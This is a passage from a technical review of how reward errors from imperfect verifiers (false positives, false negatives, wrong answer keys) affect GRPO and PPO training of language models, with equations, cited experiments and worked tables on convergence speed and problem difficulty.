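At a pass rate of 20%, p is 0.8 and p²(1 − p)² is 0.0256. A perfect verifier has σ = 0.40, so p falls at a rate of 0.064η. With 20% errors of each kind, σ is 0.47 and p falls at 0.033η, about half as fast.

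Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines which way p moves. If J is above zero, p falls toward 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, the policy only drifts at random. If J is below zero, p rises toward 1 and the policy loses whatever skill it had.

Real policies can be right or wrong in several ways. Rad and colleagues show that having K correct and M wrong approaches multiplies the rate by a factor between 1/K + 1/M and 2. The factor is always positive, so the direction stays the same, but p falls more slowly when the wrong responses are spread over many different mistakes. The equation also assumes small steps, fresh rollouts and fixed error rates, and it ignores any effect that training on one problem has on the others.

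### The boundary at J = 0

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems. They treated unit-test results as the true verdicts and flipped some at random, separately for each response. Each run lasted two epochs, or 1,410 steps, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The scores below are averages over five runs on 594 held-out problems. Before this training, the model scored about 12.8%.

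| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy switches from rising to falling at the boundary the equation predicts, but the speed of the change fits less well. At J = −0.1, the equation predicts a push at most a tenth as strong as that from clean rewards. Yet this run lost nearly all of its accuracy in the time the clean run took to gain 8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies may write longer responses, which hit the length limit and receive no reward. That would add false negatives and lower J further.

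In the two runs at J = 0.3, the better result under false negatives follows from σ(p) at the start of training. Because few responses are correct then, 70% false positives make the rewards vary much more than 70% false negatives do (σ is 0.44 against 0.19), which makes the initial push toward correct answers less than half as strong. The paper instead links the result to convergence rates late in training, but those rates favor the verifier without false negatives.

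### Two rates of convergence

When J is above zero, the equation predicts that p approaches 0 in both the clean and the noisy run, though at different speeds. The gap between them in percentage points must therefore eventually close.

With a perfect verifier, the rewards become nearly uniform as the policy improves, and σ(p) shrinks toward √p. GRPO divides by this number, so the rare wrong response receives an ever larger negative advantage. The equation becomes dp/dt ≈ −ηp^(3/2), and the remaining error is

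p ≈ 4/(η²t²)

False negatives prevent this acceleration. Even a policy that is always right then receives a mixture of rewards, so σ(p) levels off at σ₀ = √(FNR(1 − FNR)). The equation becomes dp/dt ≈ −(ηJ/σ₀)p², and the remaining error is

p ≈ σ₀/(ηJt)

Late in training, cutting the error tenfold therefore takes √10, or about 3.2, times as many steps with clean rewards and 10 times as many with false negatives. The ratio of the noisy error to the clean error is ησ₀t/(4J), which grows in proportion to t. False positives alone don't have this effect, because a policy that is always right never triggers them. With only false positives, the error falls as 4/(η²Jt²).

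The table below comes from solving the full equation numerically. Training starts at a pass rate of 20%, and the learning rate is set so that the clean run reaches 50% in 100 steps.

| Verifier | J | Steps to 50% | To 90% | To 99% | To 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 100 | 280 | 760 | 2,200 |
| 40% false positives | 0.6 | 180 | 420 | 1,050 | 2,900 |
| 20% of each | 0.6 | 180 | 520 | 2,700 | 23,000 |
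| 40% false negatives | 0.6 | 140 | 510 | 3,100 | 28,000 |

After 280 steps, the clean run is at 90% and the run with 20% errors of each kind is at about 70%. After 2,200 steps, they are at 99.9% and 98.7%. The gap shrinks from about 20 points to about 1, but the ratio of the noisy policy's mistakes to the clean policy's grows from about 3 to about 13.

Rad and colleagues give the rule of thumb that noise multiplies the required steps by 1/J, so a J of 0.5 roughly doubles them. With 20% errors of each kind, J is 0.6 and the rule gives a factor of 1.7. That is close to the table's factors of 1.8 for reaching 50% and 1.9 for reaching 90%, but the factor for reaching 99.9% is about ten. The rule would hold throughout under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With clean rewards, its error also falls as 1/t, and random reward errors only slow that decline by a constant factor.

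The ratio of noisy to clean error also needs large groups to keep growing. In a group of G responses with one mistake, a perfect verifier gives that mistake an advantage of −√(G − 1), however rare mistakes have become overall. Groups without a mistake produce no update. Once mistakes are rarer than about one per group, the clean run therefore stops accelerating, and its error falls as 1/t, like the noisy run's. With 20% reward errors of each kind, the ratio then settles at about 2 for groups of eight and a little over 5 for groups of 64. Rad and colleagues used groups of eight, so even a much longer run would not have shown the ratio growing without limit.

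### Flipping whole groups and single responses

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported the result that did most to suggest that reward noise is harmless. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and, for selected problems, flipped the rewards of all four rollouts. They used PPO without a KL penalty. PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, instead of with a group average.

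When the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, the model's best score on MATH-500 was 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. The published curves stop at 150 steps because the scores had levelled off. Only the critic was learning during the first 20 steps, so the policy was trained for about 130 steps.

Flipping 40% of the rewards reduces J to 0.2, which by the rule of thumb should make training about five times slower, but Lv and colleagues report rapid convergence. The equation describes GRPO, so it may not fit PPO exactly, and Adam, a common optimizer, partly offsets any uniform weakening of the gradient. Elicitation probably explains more of the discrepancy. Lv and colleagues' model started at 5% on MATH-500, whereas Wu, Wang and colleagues measured 40.8% for the same model in a different setup, so much of the improvement must have come from skills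 the model already had.

In another of their runs, the reward depended only on stock phrases such as "First I need to", not on the answer, and the model still peaked at 70.21%. With further training, its score fell. The model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the correct answer. A high score after a hundred steps therefore did not guarantee that the reward would support a longer run.

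The same paper contains a much worse result for Llama-3.1-8B, which Gupta and Joshi record as collapsing at 30% flips, where J is 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the model's poor tolerance to weak reasoning ability. Under the law of motion, however, a weak model with a positive J learns slowly but doesn't collapse. Random movement may explain the collapse. The equation describes the average update, but with four rollouts per problem, the actual updates can differ greatly from that average, which matters more when the signal is weak.

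Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they thought flipping single responses would slow convergence but barely affect the final score. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared the two methods and found the opposite. They trained with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, rewarding each program for the share of three unit tests it passed. They drew new errors at a rate of 10% each time a problem came up. The table gives the average reward, in percent, on 90 validation problems under the correct tests.

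| What they flipped | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.0 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 88.4 |
| All results for a group | 89.1 | 88.3 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| One test for a whole group | 89.3 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests for one response | 86.4 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| One test for one response | 85.4 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 86.4 |

Most rows with partial or single-response flips are based on one or two runs. Still, flipping single responses lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points in both models, while flipping whole groups lowered it by at most one point.

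The difference comes from how GRPO computes advantages. Flipping every reward in a group reverses the sign of each advantage and changes nothing else. If a share f of groups is flipped, the expected advantages are 1 − 2f times the clean ones, or 80% at a flip rate of 10%. Groups in which every response is correct still produce no update. If single responses are flipped instead at the same 10% rate, a group of eight correct responses contains at least one wrong reward 57% of the time. When exactly one reward is wrong, that correct response receives an advantage of −2.65. These updates cancel out on average, but they add random movement and keep σ(p) from shrinking.

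For this reason, whole-group flips can't show the late slowdown that the equation predicts for independent errors. They multiply the clean rate by 1 − 2f at every stage, so a flip rate of 10% requires 25% more steps whether the policy is at 50% or 99%. The tolerance that Lv and colleagues found therefore doesn't apply to a verifier whose errors are independent across responses.

Plesner and colleagues studied whole-group flips most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B per error rate. At flip rates up to 20%, the score averaged over evaluations at steps 239 and 259 stayed within one point of the 89.0% from clean training. At 30%, it was 2.0 points lower. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss remains possible. Performance dropped substantially at 40%, where the model solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared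 with 81.4% after clean training. The share solved at least once in 16 attempts still matched the clean run. The model could therefore still find the solutions but produced them less often, as one would expect if noise had delayed its training.

Their runs with Llama 3.1 8B show that long training can lower a model's score even without verifier errors. With clean rewards, the model peaked at 65.8% after about 60 steps and ended at 50.5%. With 10% of groups flipped, it peaked at 65.1% and ended at 54.2%. If we compared only the final scores, noise would appear to have helped.

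### Larger losses under a KL penalty

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) found much larger losses. They flipped the reward of each response independently and trained mostly with Dr. GRPO. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the benchmark it was trained for. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems and MATH of competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | Clean (J = 1) | 10% FP, 20% FN (J = 0.7) | 30% FP, 40% FN (J = 0.3) | 40% FP, 50% FN (J = 0.1) |
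|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3 | 69.4 | 62.2 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7 | 59.8 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9 | 39.7 | 34.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8 | 51.0 | 52.6 | – |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2 | 39.5 | 24.9 | – |

The losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points. These runs used a KL penalty, which is part of the explanation. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that under a fixed penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which GRPO settles, however long training lasts, because they weaken the reward while the pull toward the starting model stays the same. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add a penalty to their equation. The prediction that noisy runs catch up applies only when there is no KL penalty.

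The training objective also left out clipping. Gupta and Joshi report that adding it back in a short test raised the score under noise by about 6 points, so some of the damage came from the setup. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude from the test that clipping steadies the updates but doesn't remove the effect of the errors.

Neither the penalty nor the missing clipping explains why Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing while Qwen3-4B lost 27 points at the same error rates. Size doesn't explain it either, since the larger model did worse. The most tolerant model was a Llama, which contradicts any simple rule that Qwen models withstand noise and Llama models don't. Llama-3.2-3B also scored higher at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7, which suggests that differences of a point or two in this table are due to chance.

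Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) also kept a KL penalty in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, their runs ended with worse performance than runs with clean rewards, as the theory predicts for that setup.

A second experiment shows how much it matters that the errors are random. They set false positives at 20% and made false negatives depend on the format, at 5% for some formats and 45% for others. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, and for random errors the equation predicts improvement at both values. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks nevertheless fell from 20.3% to 17.6% during training. The same rewards still held useful information, because runs that corrected for the error rates scored above 31%.

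### Errors that real checkers make

Real checkers' mistakes are rarely random either. Rule-based mathematics checkers mostly reject correct answers in unexpected notation. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% were correct. This is a share of the rejections, so the false-negative rate can be much lower. *TinyV* (2025) describes a small language model that corrects such rejections during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised the final score from 51.82% to 54.46%. Training also converged faster, so the false negatives had slowed learning as well as lowering the final score. A policy can learn to avoid these rejections by using the accepted notation, but in these runs that evidently didn't close the gap.

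Learned judges produced less regular results. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% with real tests. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on open-ended questions, using reward models of different accuracy. Training with an 85% accurate reward model gave a net win rate only 4% higher than training with a 75% accurate one, but a 65% accurate one led to clearly worse responses. In both experiments, a moderately worse judge did little harm, while a much worse one did far more. The judges differed in which errors they made as well as how often they made them, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of error type and error rate.

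### Which runs were long enough

Testing whether a noisy run catches up requires a clean run that has stopped improving and a noisy run that continues well beyond that point, with no KL penalty. The longest of these runs, by Rad and colleagues, lasted 1,410 steps, but their clean model reached only 20.8% and was still far from the stage that the convergence rates describe. Their experiment tests the direction of learning, and they leave the final outcome open. With more training, the 2.2-point gap at J = 0.7 could have closed or persisted.

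The scores of Lv and colleagues did level off, with the clean run and the run with 40% flips 3.8 points apart. If their batch size of 128 refers to problems, 150 steps covered about a third of the training set, so the model saw those problems only once and the rest never. The plateau was also measured on test problems, while the equation concerns training problems, and a model can stop improving at 76% on MATH-500 for reasons unrelated to the verifier. The runs of Plesner and colleagues come closer to showing equal endpoints, but only for whole-group flips of up to 20%, and with a margin of error of two or three points.

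The arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues are better suited to the question, because their clean runs nearly mastered the task within 500 steps. Gupta and Joshi classify the effect of random errors in these experiments as a delay, except that an OLMo model with 50% false negatives ended lower. That exception could reflect a true ceiling or the slow 1/t approach that false negatives are supposed to cause, which look alike at 500 steps. In the numerical example above, training with a verifier that has 20% errors of each kind takes 2,700 steps to reach 99%, compared with 760 for the clean run. A decisive experiment would therefore have to run several times longer than its clean baseline needs.

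## Why the same error rate costs more on hard problems

Rad and colleagues began their experiments on random errors with a model that solved 12.8% of its problems, and Egashira and colleagues began at about 20%. Training meant to teach new skills often starts with problems the model solves only once in a hundred or a thousand attempts. Almost every response to these problems is wrong, so even a small rate of false positives produces more rewards for wrong responses than for correct ones.

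### One verifier at three pass rates

The figures in this table are calculated rather than measured, for a verifier with 10% false positives and 10% false negatives (J = 0.8). The calculations assume random errors drawn separately for each response, the same error rates at every pass rate, and no KL penalty.

| | 50% pass rate | 1% pass rate | 0.1% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rewarded responses that are correct | 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
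| Slow-down in very large groups | 1.25× | 3.9× | 12× |
| Slow-down in groups of 16 | 1.25× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| Groups of 16 with unequal rewards, perfect verifier | about 100% | 15% | 1.6% |
| Groups of 16 with unequal rewards, noisy verifier | about 100% | 84% | 82% |

At a pass rate of 1%, a thousand responses contain 10 correct ones and 990 wrong ones. The verifier rewards 9 of the correct responses and 99 of the wrong ones, so only 8.3% of the rewards go to correct responses. False positives are the main reason this share is so low, since removing the false negatives would raise it only to 9.2%. Even a false-positive rate of 0.9% would send half of the rewards to wrong responses.

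The slowdown in very large groups follows from the law of motion that Rad and colleagues derived. Errors change only one factor in that equation, J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without errors, so learning takes 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as many steps. At 1%, the noisy verifier's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.31 instead of 0.10, and the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong responses falls from about 10 to 2.6. The slowdown shrinks as the model improves, so going from 1% to 50% takes about 2.3 times as many steps as with clean rewards.

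False positives do more harm than false negatives, as the runs at J = 0.3 showed, and the difference is even larger on hard problems. According to the same equation, at a pass rate of 1%, a verifier with 20% false negatives and no false positives slows learning by a factor of 1.1. One with 20% false positives and no false negatives slows it by a factor of 5.1, although J is 0.8 in both cases.

The equation assumes very large groups, though, and this matters most when correct responses are rare. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G responses contains both correct and incorrect ones. The same formula gives the chance of unequal rewards if q is the share of responses that earn a reward:

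1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G

With a perfect verifier and a pass rate of 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 have unequal rewards, and the rest produce no update. A lone success in a group has an advantage of at most √15, or about 3.9. These limits keep the clean run from benefiting fully from the rarity of its successes, so noise makes the average push toward correct responses only 1.7 times weaker, at pass rates of both 1% and 0.1%.

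With smaller groups, the main problem is random movement. At a pass rate of 1%, the noisy verifier produces unequal rewards in 84% of groups, but 83% of those groups contain no correct response. If such a group has a single false positive, that wrong response gets an advantage of 3.9 and the update makes it more likely. In a run of limited length, these updates cancel only partly.

Hard problems can also disturb what the model learns from easier ones. Suppose half the problems in a batch have a pass rate of 50% and half have a pass rate of 0.1%. With a perfect verifier, nearly all updates come from the easier half. With the noisy verifier, the hard half supplies about 45% of the groups with unequal rewards, and almost all of its rewards are errors. DAPO's filter would keep these groups because it removes only groups with equal rewards. Problems this hard are common in practice. *VeriGate*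 (2026) reports that many training prompts for the Qwen2.5-Instruct models still earned no reward after a full epoch of GRPO.

Updates from false positives cancel only if the errors are random. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a verifier that accepts the same wrong responses every time and never rejects a correct one. Under a simple policy gradient without GRPO's normalization, accepted errors contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of the rewarded responses. If the verifier accepts a tenth of the wrong responses, that share is 9% at a pass rate of 50% and 91% at a pass rate of 1%. The share doesn't necessarily keep growing, because updates that favour correct responses over rejected ones may also favour correct responses over accepted errors, and this can outweigh the push toward the errors. But if everything else is equal, that push is about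 ten times stronger on the harder problem.

### Error rates that rise with difficulty

The calculations hold the error rates fixed, but real verifiers often make more mistakes on hard problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. They measured each problem's difficulty by the models' average pass rate and divided the problems into quarters by difficulty. In mathematics, general knowledge and natural-language reasoning, the verifiers recognized a smaller share of correct solutions as problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi report from this work that one verifier rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest.

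The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On hard problems, their own answers were wrong more often, which led them to reject correct ones. Such errors appeared in 39.1% of the mistaken rejections on hard problems.

In the example with a 1% pass rate, raising the false-negative rate from 10% to 49% reduces J from 0.8 to 0.41. Learning in very large groups then slows by a factor of 7.5 instead of 3.9.

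The verifiers' ability to reject wrong solutions showed no clear trend with difficulty, except that two reasoning models did better on easier problems. It depended much more on which model had written the solution. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong math solutions but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic mistakes, while strong models made errors within coherent arguments. Qwen2.5-72B's J on Qwen3-32B's solutions was therefore at most 0.17, because J can't exceed the share of wrong responses a verifier rejects. A policy might likewise become harder to judge as it improves during training, but Zhou and colleagues only compared finished models.

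They also measured balanced accuracy, the mean of the rates at which a verifier accepts correct responses and rejects wrong ones. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. On mathematics problems with average pass rates of 10% to 30%, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65 even for the more capable verifiers, so J was only about 0.3. On hard natural-language reasoning problems, balanced accuracy fell below 0.5, which makes J negative. This can happen on multiple-choice questions when the verifier consistently picks a wrong option, because it then rejects every correct response and accepts wrong responses that chose the same option. Training on these judgments would push the policy toward the verifier's wrong answers.

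A checker with an answer key doesn't have to solve the problem, so it avoids this source of error. In figures collected by Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% on general-science questions. The science answers are harder to match by rule, though the questions may be no harder to solve.

For programs, Rad and colleagues expect test suites to become less complete and less reliable as tasks get harder, until passing the tests is almost no evidence that a program is correct, but they don't measure this. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that tests are already too weak on short exercises. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's samples that extended tests rejected, although only about half of these turned out to be wrong. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified,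 a set of repairs to real software, an automated search found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests. These percentages can't be compared directly, because one counts ordinary samples and the other counts tasks on which a deliberate attack succeeded. Neither shows how the error rate changes with difficulty within a benchmark.

Adding tests does not always improve a test suite. When language models wrote tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Such tests replace false positives with false negatives. The arithmetic above suggests that this trade can be worthwhile on hard problems, provided the new tests still accept some correct programs. If they reject every correct program, the model can't learn anything useful from the problem.

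Judge models also lose accuracy on difficult material. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 benchmark, *VerifyBench*, on which general-purpose language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8. For open-ended tasks, judges often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a response should meet. Another 2026 benchmark, *RubricEval*, tested 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, or a J of 0.11 to 0.70. Difficulty here means how hard a criterion is to judge. A task can be hard to complete but easy to judge, so these results don't show how often judges err on tasks with low pass rates.

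Graded scores create a further problem when nearly every response fails. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO gives a wrong response a positive advantage whenever its score is above the group's average. Suppose a judge scores four wrong solutions at −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.5. The last gets an advantage of +1.73, the same advantage a lone correct solution in a group of four would get under a pass/fail verifier. Even if the judge ranked the solutions sensibly, the update makes a wrong one more likely. A perfect pass/fail verifier would have given all four the same reward and left the policy unchanged.

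### Wrong labels that the model never reproduces

Some errors do less damage on hard problems. A wrong answer key rewards only responses that match it, so it misleads the model only if the model writes that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it and inactive if it can't. An inactive label gives every response in the group a reward of zero, which wastes the rollouts but doesn't teach the model anything false.

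Consider a training set in which 10% of the answer keys are wrong, the model solves each problem 1% of the time, and the checker makes no other errors. The effect depends on how often the model writes the answer in a wrong key:

| How often the model writes the wrong key's answer | Share of rewards that go to correct responses |
|---|---|
| Never | 100% |
| 1% of the time | 90% |
| 30% of the time | 23% |

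Wrong answer keys for a tenth of the problems can therefore do much less harm than rewarding a tenth of the wrong responses, which left correct responses with only 8.3% of the rewards at the same pass rate. In the best case, the problems with wrong keys just add nothing useful to training.

Whether hard problems come close to this best case depends on how the model fails at them and where the wrong keys come from. If the model's wrong answers are spread over hundreds of values, a key with a random typing error will rarely match any of them, so the problem contributes almost nothing. If the key contains a mistake that the model also tends to make, the label is active however hard the problem is, and it can reward that mistake far more often on a hard problem than on an easy one.

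Gupta and Joshi cite a run on majority-vote labels that illustrates the milder case. Only 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers seldom matched a wrong label. But reward accuracy can be misleading at low pass rates. On problems with a 1% pass rate, a checker that rejects every answer is 99% accurate, yet the model learns nothing from it.

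Yang and colleagues compared the two types of label by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive labels, they replaced the correct answer with text the model was very unlikely to write. For active labels, they replaced it during training with a wrong answer from the model's current responses. The table shows average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge. Before this training, the model scored 24.8% on the mathematics benchmarks and 27.7% on the other tests.

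| Share of labels that are wrong | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Active labels were worse at every noise level, and at 90% they left the model below its starting score on both sets of tests. With 90% inactive labels, the model still gained 11.4 points in mathematics from the remaining 80 correctly labelled problems. The results are less clear at 50% noise, where the two types differed by only 0.6 points in mathematics but by 8.1 points on the other subjects. At the same noise level, the difference in mathematics was larger for other models, at 6.3 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 6.1 for a distilled Llama model. The table has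 no run with entirely correct labels, so it doesn't show how much the first 10% of wrong labels lowered scores.

The active condition was harsher than an ordinary faulty answer key, where a wrong answer stays fixed and the model may stop producing it as it improves. Yang and colleagues kept replacing the label with an answer the model was still producing, so the label could never become inactive.

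The division between active and inactive labels is also imprecise. A language model gives almost any answer some probability, so in practice a label is active if its answer appears among the rollouts. With the eight rollouts per group that Yang and colleagues used, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in 0.8% of groups, and one with a probability of 10% appears in 57%. Training changes these probabilities, so a label can switch between active and inactive.

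Correctly labelled problems can counteract active labels, because what the model learns from them carries over. In a run with half the labels wrong, accuracy on correctly and wrongly labelled problems rose at a similar rate early in training. Later, the wrongly labelled problems fell behind. Yang and colleagues derive a limit on the share of active wrong labels that this carry-over can offset:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

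G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and γ measures how strongly learning carries over from one to the other. If correct answers are rare, few correctly labelled groups have unequal rewards, so G_c is small. G_n can remain large if the model often gives the wrong answers that the labels reward. The formula therefore implies that training tolerates fewer active wrong labels on hard problems, although Yang and colleagues did not test this by varying difficulty.

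The derivation also assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong answer used as the label. This is false for many hard problems, because a common mistake can easily be more frequent than a solution the model finds once in a hundred attempts. The analysis excludes problems the model can't solve at all.

### Hard training problems and hard test sets

Studies often report that wrong labels do the most harm on hard benchmarks. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found its largest loss on AIME, where a model trained entirely on wrong labels scored 11.4% below one trained on clean data. Gupta and Joshi report a loss of 9.0 points on MATH-500. But AIME was used only for testing, and both results came from the same training problems, so the comparison doesn't show that errors do more damage when the training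 problems are hard.

A model can do worse on a hard test because of habits it learned on easier problems. In the same study, the average response shrank from 1,343 tokens with clean labels to 932 when all the labels were wrong. The paper suggests that noisy rewards discourage the long exploration that hard problems need. This would explain why scores dropped more on AIME even though the reward errors during training were the same.

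Cai and colleagues likewise trained on one problem set, DeepScaleR, and tested on six benchmarks of different difficulty. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) varied how often the verifier's verdict was flipped but used only GSM8K, whose grade-school problems cover a narrow range of difficulty. Yang and colleagues varied the type and share of wrong labels in one set of mathematics problems. Egashira and colleagues deliberately kept initial pass rates similar, which removed difficulty as a variable.

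Wu, Wang and colleagues varied how familiar the task was, and Mao and colleagues varied the model's starting skill, but neither group tested rewards that were mostly but not always right. El Mansouri and colleagues tested several error rates on both grade-school and competition problems, but they used different models for the two, so a larger loss on one could come from the model rather than the difficulty of the problems.

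Neither Gupta and Joshi's survey nor any of the studies above describes an experiment that varies both the noise level and the difficulty of the training problems for a single model. One may exist elsewhere, but for now the claim that a fixed error rate does more harm on harder training problems rests on calculation and indirect evidence.

Researchers could test this directly by sorting one pool of problems by a model's starting pass rate, training the model separately on each difficulty level at several error rates, and evaluating it on problems of matching difficulty. Changing the group size would also help identify the cause of any damage. If noise mainly weakens the average push toward correct answers, larger groups should widen the relative gap in learning speed between clean and noisy runs. With 10% errors of each kind and a 1% pass rate, the calculated slow-down is 1.7 times in groups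 of 16 and about 2.7 times in groups of 64. If noise mainly adds random movement, larger groups should narrow the gap in final accuracy because they average out more of the errors.

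## Long runs on labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

Random reward errors partly cancel over a long run, but a label that matches one of the model's habitual mistakes rewards that mistake every time the model makes it, so longer training reinforces it. The damage depends largely on whether the labels stay fixed. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 600 steps on a fixed answer key made up of its own wrong answers lowered its accuracy by about ten points. Recomputing the labels from the model's current answers during training has reduced accuracy almost to zero.

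### Fixed wrong labels

Shao and colleagues found that training on incorrect labels, which were Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own most common answers, worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these incorrect labels in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checker did not recognize the correct value because it was written in a different notation.

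They then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a symbolic checker compared the labels with those lists, and GPT-5 judged the labels that the checker had not matched. This removed 16.4% of the labels and left 12,769 problems. If exactly 16.4% of the original labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct labels only about 1% of the time, so a few correct labels may remain. But a manual check of 100 of the judge's final decisions found no mistakes, so the first sample may have contained unusually many correct labels by chance.

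After three epochs of GRPO (about 600 steps) on the cleaned wrong labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. An appendix gives slightly different drops, including the 11.4 points on AIME mentioned earlier. Training on the wrong labels also worked no better than rewarding any boxed answer, whereas in the original experiments it had scored 10 points higher.

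The cleaning may not explain all of this change. Zhu and Kang made only one update per batch of rollouts, so GRPO's clipping had no effect, and clipping may have contributed to the original gains. Training on the uncleaned labels with the new settings would show how much of the difference comes from the 16.4%.

Accuracy over the course of training shows the effect of length better than the final scores do. With clean labels, average accuracy rose steadily until about step 600, whereas with wrong labels it peaked around step 200 and then declined. The run that rewarded only the format levelled off early and stayed level, so long training alone did not cause the decline. A comparison at step 200 would have shown a smaller gap between clean and wrong labels, because accuracy was still rising with clean labels and had not yet fallen with wrong ones.

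At 64 problems per step, one pass through the 12,769 problems takes 200 steps, so the decline began around when the model started seeing the same wrong labels a second time. The timing is only approximate, but it's what one would expect if seeing a wrong label once has only a small effect on the model, while seeing it repeatedly teaches the model the wrong answer.

These labels were easy to match because the starting model already tended to give those answers. During training the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on the clean ones, and its entropy was 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop, in which the model earns reward for what it already tends to write and has little incentive to explore. The pass@k results support this explanation. After training on wrong labels, the model beat the starting model only at k = 1. With more attempts per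 problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the starting model, while the model trained on clean data solved the most at every k.

Labels unrelated to the problem were worse still. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random integers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy collapsed by the end of the second epoch, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started. An integer answer in that range has a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching its label, so a batch of 1,024 responses would average about one match at most. Rewards given at random with that same probability still improved the model in Shao and colleagues' runs, though those lasted only 300 steps and used clipping.

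The difference is probably because random integers, unlike coin flips, favor some responses over others. A guess of 17 has a small chance of a reward on every problem, while a correct answer of √2 or 4,096 has none. Working through a problem therefore brings no more reward than guessing a number in the range the integers are drawn from, and two epochs gave the model time to stop working through problems.

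### Partly wrong labels and human errors

Few real datasets have only wrong labels. When Zhu and Kang varied the share of wrong labels, the average loss grew from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and they found no share small enough to be harmless. The loss was roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels, a milder pattern than Yang and colleagues found for labels that follow the model's current mistakes. In that setting, 90% wrong labels left the model below its starting score.

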